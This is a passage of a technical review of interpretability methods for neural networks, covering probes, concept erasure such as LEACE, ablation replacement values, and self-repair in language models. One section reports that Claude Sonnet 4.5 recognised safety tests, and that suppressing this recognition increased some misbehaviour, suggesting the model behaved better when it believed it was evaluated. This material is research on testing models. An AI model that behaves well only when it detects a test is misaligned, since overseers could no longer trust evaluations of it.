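A successful probe is enough to establish the first criterion, that information about a property $Z$ is present in the activations $h$. The information $I(Z;h)$ that the activations carry about $Z$ is at least $H(Z)-L$, where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ before anyone looks at the activations and $L$ is the probe's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss).

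The second criterion requires a removal test. Harding defines an "ablate" intervention as a change $a$ to the activations that meets two conditions. It must make probes for $Z$ less certain of their answers,

$$H\big(g_Z(a(h(s)))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h(s))\big)$$

where $g_Z$ is a probe and $H$ measures how spread out its predictions are. This has to hold for every successful probe that reads $Z$ in a way the later layers plausibly could. The intervention must also leave the predictions of probes for every other property $Y$ approximately as they were:

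$$g_Y(a(h(s))) \approx g_Y(h(s))$$

The system uses the information about $Z$ on input $s$ if and only if such an intervention makes its output worse.

The second condition guards against wrongly concluding that a model uses some information. In the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", a model should prefer "waves" to "wave". If a researcher removes information about whether the nouns are singular or plural, and the model becomes indifferent between the two verbs, it seems to have been using that information. But if the same change also scrambled the information about which noun is the subject, that could explain the failure just as well. Nobody can check every other property, so Harding suggests checking a generous list of plausible ones and comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size.

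Harding's "if and only if" makes her test a strong form of the removal criterion, applied to information instead of components. It therefore has the same problem with redundancy. Information can count as unused just because later layers can use a second copy, and Harding acknowledges that backup mechanisms could cancel an intervention's effect. The test also cannot detect what philosophers call tacit representation, in which a network follows a rule that none of its states represents.

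To test for misrepresentation, the researcher corrects information instead of removing it. In Harding's hypothetical example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that the probes classify the word as a noun, leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word. This is an experimental version of the philosophers' example of a horse that looks like a dog in bad light. The state is an error because of how the rest of the system uses it.

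### Why a probe cannot show use

Researchers train a probe on the activations at some layer and the correct labels, without using the later layers. If they replaced all the later layers with a device that always outputs the word "the", the probe's accuracy would not change. So that accuracy can't be evidence about what the later layers do with the information.

A powerful probe may also compute the property itself, because activations keep most of the information in the input. Researchers limit this by using simple probes, or by checking that a probe of the same design can't memorise random labels. With these precautions, a probe's success is stronger evidence that the information is in a usable format, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

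BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words, seems to contain readable information in layers where that information has little effect. Linear probes read a word's part of speech best from BERT's earlier layers. *LEACE* (2023) describes an experiment that erased part of speech from one layer at a time and measured how well BERT could still predict words. The erasure had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and hurt prediction most at layer 11, so a researcher who had only the probe results would have looked for the important layers in the wrong place.

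BERT may still have used the part-of-speech information in its early layers. Its input in this experiment included the words, so if an early layer lost the fact that "car" is a noun, a later layer could presumably recover it from the word.

### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure alters activations so that a given class of classifiers, usually linear ones, can no longer read a chosen property from them. One method, iterative nullspace projection, works in rounds:

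1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Delete the part of each activation that the probe reads. If the probe reads a single direction $w$ of length 1, the new activation is $h' = h-(w\cdot h)\,w$.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no new linear probe does better than guessing.

Suppose a layer has only two coordinates. The second holds the tense of the sentence, 1 for past and −1 for present. The first holds the tense plus the number of the subject, 1 for plural and −1 for singular. A past-tense sentence therefore gives (2, 1) if its subject is plural and (0, 1) if it is singular. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives the subject's number. A linear probe trained on the four possible sentences will find this direction, (1, −1), and the first round deletes it.

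The first round does not remove all the information about grammatical number. The four points now lie on a single line, and the plural ones are still higher on average. A rule that calls only the highest point plural gets three sentences out of four right. So a second round deletes the remaining direction, and every activation becomes (0, 0). This removes the rest of the information about number, but it also unintentionally removes the information about tense.

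| Sentence | Original | Projection, round 1 | Projection, round 2 | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural, past | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| plural, present | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| singular, past | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| singular, present | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The last column shows a newer method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which removes grammatical number in one step and keeps the tense. It relies on a theorem that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. In the example, the average activation before LEACE is (1, 0) for plural sentences and (−1, 0) for singular ones. Afterward, it is (0, 0) for both.

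The class averages are what matter because a linear probe's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average activation. If plural and singular sentences have the same average activation, every linear probe gives them the same average score. Letting the score vary around that average can't reduce the expected error below that of a constant guess, at least for the convex error measures that probes normally use. If the average activations differ, a probe can improve on the constant guess under the standard cross-entropy loss by letting its score vary slightly along the direction of the difference.

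Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ keeps only the part that is correlated with the property, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from $x$. In the example, this subtracts $x_1-x_2$ from the first coordinate, which removes the number exactly. Setting the first coordinate to its average value, zero, would also equalise the class averages and preserve the tense, but the mean squared change would be 2, compared with 1 for LEACE.

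### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues turned nullspace projection into a removal test. They erased a property such as part of speech from BERT's activations, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much worse the model predicted words. Deleting almost anything from a network does some harm, so they compared the result with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. Only damage beyond what the random deletion causes counts as evidence that the model uses the property.

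Nullspace projection is imprecise for this purpose. When *LEACE* repeated the experiment with 18 parts of speech, twenty rounds of projection removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, yet a probe could still identify part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions. The damage peaked at layer 6 with projection and at layer 11 with LEACE. The random control removed only 18 directions, which made it a fair comparison for LEACE but was far too few for a fair comparison with projection.

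*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) gives each method a random control of its own. These are word-prediction scores for BERT when the word to be predicted is hidden:

| Method | Property erased | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 56.98 | |
| Nullspace projection | 16.96 | 9.24 |
| Mean projection | 44.61 | 56.70 |
| LEACE | 48.20 | 56.54 |

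Nullspace projection lowered BERT's score from 56.98 to 16.96, but the random deletion lowered it even further, so this comparison gives no evidence that BERT depends on the property. Without that control, the 40-point drop would look like strong evidence of dependence. Mean projection, which deletes the directions in which the class averages differ, and LEACE both do much less incidental damage. The property's estimated effect is modest, at about 12 points with mean projection and 8 with LEACE.

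All these experiments erased the property at only one layer, so later layers could rebuild it. *LEACE* therefore also describes "concept scrubbing", which erases the property at every layer. Erasing it at one layer changes the activations at all later layers, so the researchers worked through the layers in order. They fitted an eraser to the first layer, applied it, ran the altered activations on to the second layer, fitted an eraser there, and continued to the last layer.

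They measured the scrubbed models' error in predicting text, in bits per byte. Meta's open model LLaMA 7B had an error of 0.69 both intact and after random erasure. Scrubbing part-of-speech information raised the error to 1.73. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, so using it would have greatly exaggerated how much the model relies on part of speech.

Even LEACE may have exaggerated how much some models depend on part of speech. In Pythia 12B, scrubbing raised the error from 0.62 to 3.20, whereas guessing tokens from their overall frequency alone gives an error of 2.66. A model that had lost only part of speech should do at least as well as that, so some of the damage probably came from activations unlike any that the later layers had received in training.

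### What erasure leaves behind and what it takes along

LEACE guarantees only that linear probes fail. Suppose plural sentences give the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and singular ones give (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every plural sentence and −1 for every singular one, and a later nonlinear layer could compute something similar.

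In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much information survives erasure in practice. They erased attributes such as high cheekbones from four vision models' activations for photographs of faces. They then measured the probability that a classifier would rank a photograph with the attribute above one without it; guessing gives 0.5. On the photographs used to fit the eraser, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new photographs, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the vision model, and small nonlinear networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

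If a network's behaviour does not change after a linear erasure, the network may still be using the information. This problem is less serious if networks store features linearly, and *LEACE* cites evidence that they store many features this way. A linear eraser could then remove most of what later layers use. *LEACE* also conjectures that no general method can hide a property from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data were generated.

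Erasure can also remove too much, because properties are often correlated in the data. He and colleagues give an example from 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, in which air around the lung makes it collapse, by inserting a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube also showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. When the researchers erased the presence of a tube from one model's activations and trained a new linear probe to diagnose pneumothorax, the probe's score fell from 0.907 to 0.731.

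Read as a removal test, this suggests that the diagnosis relied heavily on seeing the tube. Some of it probably did, since tubes are a known shortcut for such classifiers. But LEACE would lower the score even for a diagnosis that ignored tubes completely. Suppose that having the disease raises the diagnostic score by $d$, with or without a tube. Because the disease is so much commoner among patients with tubes, the average scores of the two groups differ by

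$$(0.88-0.11)\,d=0.77\,d$$

LEACE has to make these averages equal. If $d$ stays the same, the scores of patients with tubes must fall by $0.77d$ relative to those of patients without tubes. The gap between a sick patient with a tube and a healthy patient without one then shrinks from $d$ to $0.23d$.

He and colleagues tested a version of LEACE that avoids this shift. This version equalises the tube and no-tube averages separately for patients with the disease and patients without it. The diagnostic score then fell only to 0.865, so about three quarters of the original loss disappeared. The new version also did better on images that contained no tube, so it was not simply preserving the shortcut. Most of the apparent reliance on tubes was a side effect of how LEACE handles correlated properties.

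These figures come from probes trained after the erasure, so the probes could adapt to it. A small nonlinear network trained the same way lost only 0.021. In a removal test, the later layers are not retrained, so the erasure might impair them more.

The choice of score can hide the fact that a model uses some information. *LEACE* also reports an experiment in which a classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's activations for their short biographies. When gender was erased from those activations, accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, but the gap between women and men in how often the classifier got their profession right fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The classifier had been using information about gender, or something closely tied to it, in a way that barely affected overall accuracy.

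### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

AI companies have a practical reason to separate the information a model contains from the information it uses. A model that recognises a safety test may behave well because it is being tested, in which case the result is little evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. A probe can show that the model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. Researchers have to suppress that distinction and run the test again to learn whether it affects the model's behaviour.

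One way to do this is steering, which means changing the activations along a chosen direction while the model runs. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering to delete a concept is a special case of LEACE. The two methods are the same when the activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Otherwise, deleting the direction between the class averages still prevents linear probes from detecting the concept, but it changes the activations more than necessary, as zeroing the first coordinate did in the example above.

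Anthropic describes a test of this kind in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report it published with the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said during evaluations that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers suppressed internal representations associated with this recognition, using random directions as a control, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent. By the weak form of the removal criterion, this is evidence that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests.

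The chest X-ray example is a reason for caution, however. Safety tests tend to be contrived and to contain an unusual temptation to do harm, so a direction that separates these tests from ordinary conversations may also carry information that a request is suspicious or dangerous. Suppressing it could make a model less wary in general, even if the model had not been relying on a belief that it was being tested. Suppressing random directions doesn't control for this, because they are unlikely to carry much of that information. Harding's second condition suggests a better check, which is whether probes can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones about as well after the suppression as before.

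## What replaces the removed part

Every removal described so far has been a substitution. Later layers always receive a list of the same length, so every slot has to hold something. Oskin (2026) writes in *Through the Looking Glass* that a transformer has "no null value" for a component's output. Lakretz and colleagues set unit 776 to zero, Ye used an average, and LEACE uses an edited copy of the original activation.

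*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral replacement for a component's output, because the later layers learned their weights with the usual output present.

### Four replacement values

Researchers mostly choose among four values:

- Zero replacement sets the component's output to 0. It shows what happens when the component adds nothing.
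- Mean replacement uses the component's average output over a set of inputs. It keeps whatever is the same for every input, and so shows whether the task depends on how the output varies.
- Resample replacement uses the component's output on another input, drawn at random. It shows whether the output has to match the current input.
- Contrasting-input replacement, usually called counterfactual ablation, uses the output on an input that differs from the current one in a chosen respect. It shows whether the component carries that difference.

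For the last kind, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses prompts such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", which a model should continue with a number above 89. The contrasting prompt changes the first year to 1801, so any number above 01 fits.

The four can disagree about the same component. Suppose an attention head writes 12 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 8 when it is singular. A second component also tracks the subject, and writes 0.5 for plural and −0.5 for singular. With $a$ for the head's output and $b$ for the second component's, later layers compute

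$$d=(a-10)+b$$

and the network chooses a plural verb if $d$ is positive. The test has four sentences, three plural and one singular, so the head's mean output is 11.

| Replacement | Value written in | $d$, plural sentences | $d$, singular sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 or 8 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | −9.5 | −10.5 | 25% |
| Mean | 11 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Resample | 12 (three times in four) or 8 | 2.5 or −1.5 | 1.5 or −2.5 | 62.5% on average |
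| Contrasting input | 8 for plural, 12 for singular | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0% |

If failure means an accuracy below 70%, the head is necessary under every replacement except the mean. If the threshold is 50%, the head is also unnecessary under resampling. Replacing the head's output with zero does so much harm because the later layers always subtract 10, which pushes $d$ far outside its normal range and makes the network choose a singular verb every time. Plural sentences are more common in the test, so the mean, 11, is closer to the plural value and biases the network toward a plural verb in the singular sentence.

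### How much the choice matters in practice

Large language models have a few activations that are far larger than the rest and barely change from one text to another. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments that replaced these activations with either zeros or their mean values. In one model, zeros made perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, infinite and reduced average accuracy on a set of standard tasks to 36.75%. Mean values gave a perplexity of 5.47 on the same text and an accuracy of 68.94%, almost the same as in the intact model. Zeroing an equal number of medium-sized activations did no harm. So the model depends on these large values being present, but hardly on how they vary with the text.

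In other cases, the choice of replacement makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on a set of school maths problems by 40.6 points when they were replaced with zeros and by 36.3 when they were replaced with means. Roll and colleagues, who damaged weights instead of activations, got nearly the same results with zero as with the overall mean, because the mean weight was already close to zero.

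The choice of replacement matters more when researchers keep a few components and replace all the others to test whether the few are sufficient. Oskin identified a set of components behind each of a model's predictions. Replacing the set changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. When Oskin kept the set and replaced everything else, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Most of the components' output pushes against the predicted word, so zeroing everything outside the set also removes most of that opposing output. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) also warns that keeping only some heads and zeroing the rest can score well because it removes heads that interfere.

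Even where the zero is inserted can change the result. After the heads in a layer compute their outputs, the network multiplies those outputs by weights that mix them together. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares zeroing one head's numbers before the mixing with zeroing the same slots afterwards, an easy programming mistake. The effects of the two procedures were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

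### Lost information and misleading values

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage, which they call deletion and spoofing. In deletion, the later layers lose the information that the component carried about the current input. In spoofing, the new value itself causes damage. It may make the later layers respond as they would to a different input, as when the invented head writes 8 for a plural subject. Or it may clash with the rest of the network's activations and produce a state that never arose in training, as the zero did.

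They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the classifier lost the component's information and accounted for the uncertainty, it would give each answer a probability of 0.5. Its loss, measured by how far its probabilities have moved from the original ones (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), would be $\log 2$, about 0.69. If a researcher replaces the component's value with its value for the other input, the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

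A replacement value that is normal on its own can still form an abnormal combination with the values left in place. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer's activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre.

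They also built a small network to show how such a state can mislead a researcher. One of its units adds the first two of its four inputs, subtracts the other two, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The result is never positive on natural inputs, so the unit always outputs 0 on them. The researchers then took an input from class B, (0, 0, 1, 0), and added the average difference between class A and class B to get (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit outputs 0.5 for this input, which is enough to change the network's answer to A. Someone who expected that change would count the test as a success, although the network never reaches A through that unit on natural inputs.

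Some abnormal states are harmless because the change has no effect after it passes through later weights. But Grant and colleagues warn that an edit that looks harmless in the contexts a researcher tests can change the output in others.

Li and Janson note that the other neurons in a layer usually almost determine the value of any one neuron, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that would not occur naturally. Because they can hardly avoid such abnormal states altogether, they try to minimise the damage.

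### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start from the question of how well the model could have done without the component. They replace its output with a single constant, the same for every input, and choose the constant that keeps the model's outputs closest to the original ones:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(M_{c\leftarrow a}(x),\,M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output on input $x$, $M_{c\leftarrow a}(x)$ is its output with component $c$ held at $a$, and $L$ measures the distance between the two. The component's importance is the average value of $L$ at $a = a^*$. The method is called optimal ablation.

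The loss under the best constant can't exceed the loss under zero or mean replacement, because zero and the mean are both constants the search could have chosen. It also can't exceed the expected loss under resampling, which is an average of the losses for many constants and so can't be lower than the smallest of them. This argument doesn't cover replacement values taken from contrasting inputs, because those values depend on the current input and may still carry some information about it.

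A component that is necessary with the best constant is therefore also necessary with zero, mean or resampled values, as long as the loss and the threshold stay the same. The reverse does not always hold, because the invented head is necessary with those three replacements, but any constant between 9.5 and 10.5 keeps all four sentences correct.

In a linear network scored by squared error, the mean would be the best constant to replace the removed part. Real networks are not linear, so Li and Janson start at the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent, the kind of step-by-step adjustment used to train networks.

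Researchers tested all 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". The contrasting prompts used different names.

| Replacement | Average loss | Rank correlation with contrasting-input losses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
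| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Contrasting input | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, the optimal loss was 11.1% of the loss with zero, 17.7% of the loss with resampling and 33.0% of the loss with the mean. Li and Janson conclude that most of the damage in ordinary removal tests comes from spoofing. The results with contrasting inputs support this conclusion, since these inputs remove less information than the optimal constant does but produce a higher loss on average. But for half of the components, the optimal loss was at least 88.9% of the contrasting-input loss, so most of that gap comes from the other half.

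They also searched for the best circuit of 1,000 connections, out of the model's 32,491, while replacing what flowed through all the others. Using optimal constants as replacements gave a loss 32% lower than using values from contrasting inputs, 62% lower than using means and 88% lower than resampling. This suggests that a small part of the network can explain more of the behaviour than earlier tests had indicated.

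Later researchers have made only limited use of the method, partly because it requires so much computation. For *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) computed the constants in advance instead of adjusting them along with the circuit, but this was still too slow for larger models. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match to the full model, circuits for the names task in GPT-2 small scored 0.30 when found with optimal constants, 0.29 with means and 0.03 with contrasting inputs. However, Mueller and colleagues evaluated every circuit with contrasting inputs, which favoured circuits found the same way.

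*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) gives a formula for an approximately optimal constant, which avoids the slow search. It uses the remaining loss to decide which units to delete when shrinking a network.

### Does the best constant hide dependence?

A constant chosen to do the least harm may make a component look less important than it is. In the intact network above, the invented head supplies 2 points of the correct verb's 2.5-point lead. Holding the head at 10 does not reduce accuracy, because the second component's 0.5 points are then enough to keep the correct verb ahead.

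Li and Janson accept that their method may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They argue that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, since this duplication would waste its capacity. Their argument is not very reassuring for their own test case, because *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses the same names task in the same model to study backup heads.

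A better defence is that optimal ablation measures how much the later layers need the component's information about the current input, which is narrower than dependence. On this measure the massive activations have almost no importance, although zeroing them severely damages the model's performance. A head that wrote the same signal on every prompt in the names task, such as a signal that made a name likely to come next, would also have zero importance.

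*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets a stricter standard. It treats a part of a network as unimportant on an input only if the output stays the same no matter how much of the part is removed. The invented head fails this test. Li and Janson's measure is enough for an engineer who wants to shrink a network, because the engineer can replace the part with the best constant. But a researcher who claims that a part plays no role should have to meet the stricter standard.

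### What a lesion leaves behind

Physiologists face the same problem with less control over what replaces the removed part. Cutting destroys cells permanently and can also sever fibres that only pass through the area, as Leborgne's lesion did. Other regions then adjust while the animal recovers.

Cooling avoids some of this. Below about 20°C neurons stop passing on signals, and they recover within minutes of warming, so researchers can test the same animal with and without cooling. In one case, cats normally located about 90% of sounds. When researchers cooled any one of three auditory regions on one side of the brain, the cats located only about 10% of sounds on the opposite side. But the cold spreads and partly cools the tissue around the target. In slices of rat cortex, cooling brought neurons closer to firing and lengthened their electrical pulses, so neurons at the edge of a cooled region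 may send altered signals instead of none.

In optical silencing, researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein that suppresses their firing while a light is on. This method can spare neighbouring cells and takes effect almost at once, but the light may warm the tissue, and the neurons may fire in a burst when the light goes off.

Silencing neurons completely can also send a strong signal to the cells they connect to, much as a zero did in the invented network. For example, some neurons in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, fire steadily and hold movements back, and a pause in their firing allows a movement to start. Physiologists have no practical way to hold every neuron in a region at its average rate, as mean replacement would require, but they can try several methods on the same region. If cutting, cooling and light all impair the same ability, a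 side effect of one method is a less likely explanation.

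## When removal changes little: redundancy and compensation

A component can be load-bearing even if removing it does no harm, contrary to the strong form of the removal criterion. The lamp with two batteries was an invented example, but there are real ones in language models and brains. In some cases, researchers have identified the parts that compensated for the loss.

### The indirect object circuit

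The best-studied case is the names task in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences, and traced most of this ability to a circuit of 26 heads.

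Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others then keep later heads from attending to either "John". Finally, three name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output, which raises its score. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

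When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, other heads copied the name instead. These backup name movers did little copying in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures the change by the margin, the correct name's score minus the other name's score. Removing all three name movers lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times the total damage of removing them separately.

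If failure means losing half the margin, the strong form implies that the model does not depend on the three name movers, even as a group. Yet they are the main heads that write the answer in the intact model.

A rise in the backups' contribution doesn't prove that they preserve performance, so the researchers also blocked the rise by removing the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57. This drop was about half the 1.11 rise in the backups' contribution, presumably because other components responded to the freezing.

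### Self-repair

The direct effect of a removal is what the output would lose if every later component kept producing what it produced in the intact model. The total effect is the loss after the later components respond to the removal. If the total effect is smaller than the direct effect, the network has compensated for part of the loss within the same run, which researchers call self-repair. An ordinary removal test measures only the total effect.

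In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported self-repair between whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B. They named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that this self-repair involved late feed-forward blocks that normally reduce the score of the leading word.

In what Ahmad and colleagues call the most systematic study of self-repair, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024) traced it to at least two sources. One is normalisation. Before a transformer converts its final list of numbers into scores, it rescales the list to a standard size. Removing a component that contributed strongly to the list can make it smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what the other components contributed. The other source is a small number of neurons in late layers that counteract an earlier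 head's output, and do so less when that head is removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the amount of self-repair also varies from one input to the next.

In 2026, *Conditional Co-Ablation* proposed a method for finding the backups, and Ahmad and colleagues proposed a law for how the backups respond.

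### Finding a backup

A backup is hard to find in an intact model because it may look exactly like a component that does nothing. Suppose a network's output is

$$y=s+b+n$$

where $s$ is 1, $n$ is always 0, and $b$ is a backup that follows the rule $b=2\max(0,\,0.5-s)$. In the intact network $b$ is 0, the same as $n$. Removing either one changes nothing. A small nudge to either would change $y$ by the same amount, so methods based on gradients can't separate them. But after someone removes $s$, the backup rises to 1 and keeps $y$ at 1. Removing $b$ now lowers $y$ to 0, while removing $n$ still changes nothing.

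Conditional co-ablation uses this difference. The researcher first chooses a set of components $S$, such as the three name movers. For every other component $u$, the method compares the effect of removing $u$ after $S$ with the effect of removing $u$ alone:

$$\text{score}_u=\mathcal{E}(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}})-\mathcal{E}(z-z_{\{u\}})$$

Here $z$ is the model's list of scores for possible next words, and a subscript shows what the researcher has removed. $\mathcal{E}$ is the average squared size of a change, with more weight on words that the intact model considers likely. In the small network above, where the output is a single number, the score is 1 for the backup and 0 for the idle component. The subtraction matters because a component that is important in both conditions would otherwise look like a backup. (The difference also collects every interaction between $u$ and the members of $S$,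 without the need to test each combination.)

With the three name movers as $S$, the researchers ranked GPT-2 small's other 141 heads and checked how high the eight known backups ranked. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Method | Probability of ranking a backup higher |
|---|---|
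| Removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best method using only the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of each head's effect after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with normalisation held fixed | 0.983 |

The last row is evidence that normalisation did not create the result. An equally disruptive removal would not necessarily have exposed the same backups. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 0.40.

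These numbers slightly overstate how well the method works, because only 8 of the 141 heads are backups and many of the rest are easy to rule out. Average precision depends more on the top of the ranking, and on that measure conditional co-ablation scored 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best intact-model method. That is a large improvement, but conditional co-ablation still ranks some heads that aren't backups near the top.

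The researchers also chose eight heads by score, without using the list of known backups. Freezing these eight after removing the name movers lowered the margin by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random result varied widely. The evidence from other circuits is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with higher scores tended to do more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

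The method also requires a researcher to know in advance which components belong in $S$, and this is not obvious if removing each component alone looks harmless. Wang and colleagues solved this problem for the names task by tracing which heads wrote directly to the output.

### Every replacement as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues question whether removing a component activates a backup. They argue that later components already oppose that component in the intact model. Removing it takes away what they were responding to, so their opposition stops, and the result looks like compensation.

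To test this, they needed to vary the extent of a removal. They asked four language models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. They paired each statement with another that differed only in one stated attribute and had the opposite truth value. In each model, they found a core of one or two neurons responsible for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the correct answer.

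Suppose a core neuron has the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two values and let $\Delta=a'-a$. Ahmad and colleagues define the dose of any replacement value $v$ as

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was. A dose of 0 sets it midway between its values for true and false, and a dose of −1 gives it the value it had on the partner. Lowering the dose from 1 to 0 therefore weakens the normal signal, and a negative dose produces a signal for the wrong answer.

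The formula also makes sense of the invented attention head that wrote 12 for a plural subject and 8 for a singular one, and had a mean output of 11:

| Replacement | Dose, plural sentence | Dose, singular sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | −5 | 5 |
| Mean | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Contrasting input | −1 | −1 |

Zeroing this head distorts its signal rather than removing it. The signal becomes five times as strong in singular sentences, and in plural sentences it is reversed at five times its normal strength, so the network then chose a singular verb every time. In the real models too, zero and mean replacement gave different doses to different pairs of statements, and pairs with a small difference between the two values could receive very large ones.

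Ahmad and colleagues then held the core at a chosen dose and measured how much a later unit $r$ contributed to the correct verdict. They did this by replacing the unit's value with its value on the partner statement, where the core had the mirror-image dose, and recording how far the margin fell. Their law is that the contribution changes along a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

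The first term, $\text{own}_r$, is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal. The gain, $\gamma_r$, is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with positive gain is a relay, which passes the core's signal on, and a unit with negative gain is a counterweight. For example, a counterweight with $\text{own}_r=0$ and $\gamma_r=-1$ contributes −1 in the intact model, so it works against the correct verdict. At dose 0 it contributes nothing, so the margin is 1 higher than if the unit still contributed −1.

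If a backup component switched on only after a serious loss, its contribution would instead stay level as the dose fell, then start to rise at some threshold. An ordinary removal can't distinguish these patterns, because it tests only one dose.

Of 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted the lines using doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads in the indirect object circuit that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

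The predictions are good evidence against a sharp switch in these units. They are weaker evidence for an exactly straight line because other smooth curves might also predict the intermediate doses, as Ahmad and colleagues point out. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1, so the law does not cover the extreme doses that zero replacement can produce. The researchers also chose units whose weights promoted or suppressed words connected with truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights applies only to units selected this way, not to networks in general. Apart from the test in GPT-2 small, all the evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer.

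"Release" is also slightly misleading in some cases. When the core loses its signal, a unit with $\text{own}_r=0$ can at most stop opposing the correct verdict, whereas a unit with a positive $\text{own}_r$ can support it using information from elsewhere. Both follow the same law, but the second kind is much closer to what most people would call a backup.

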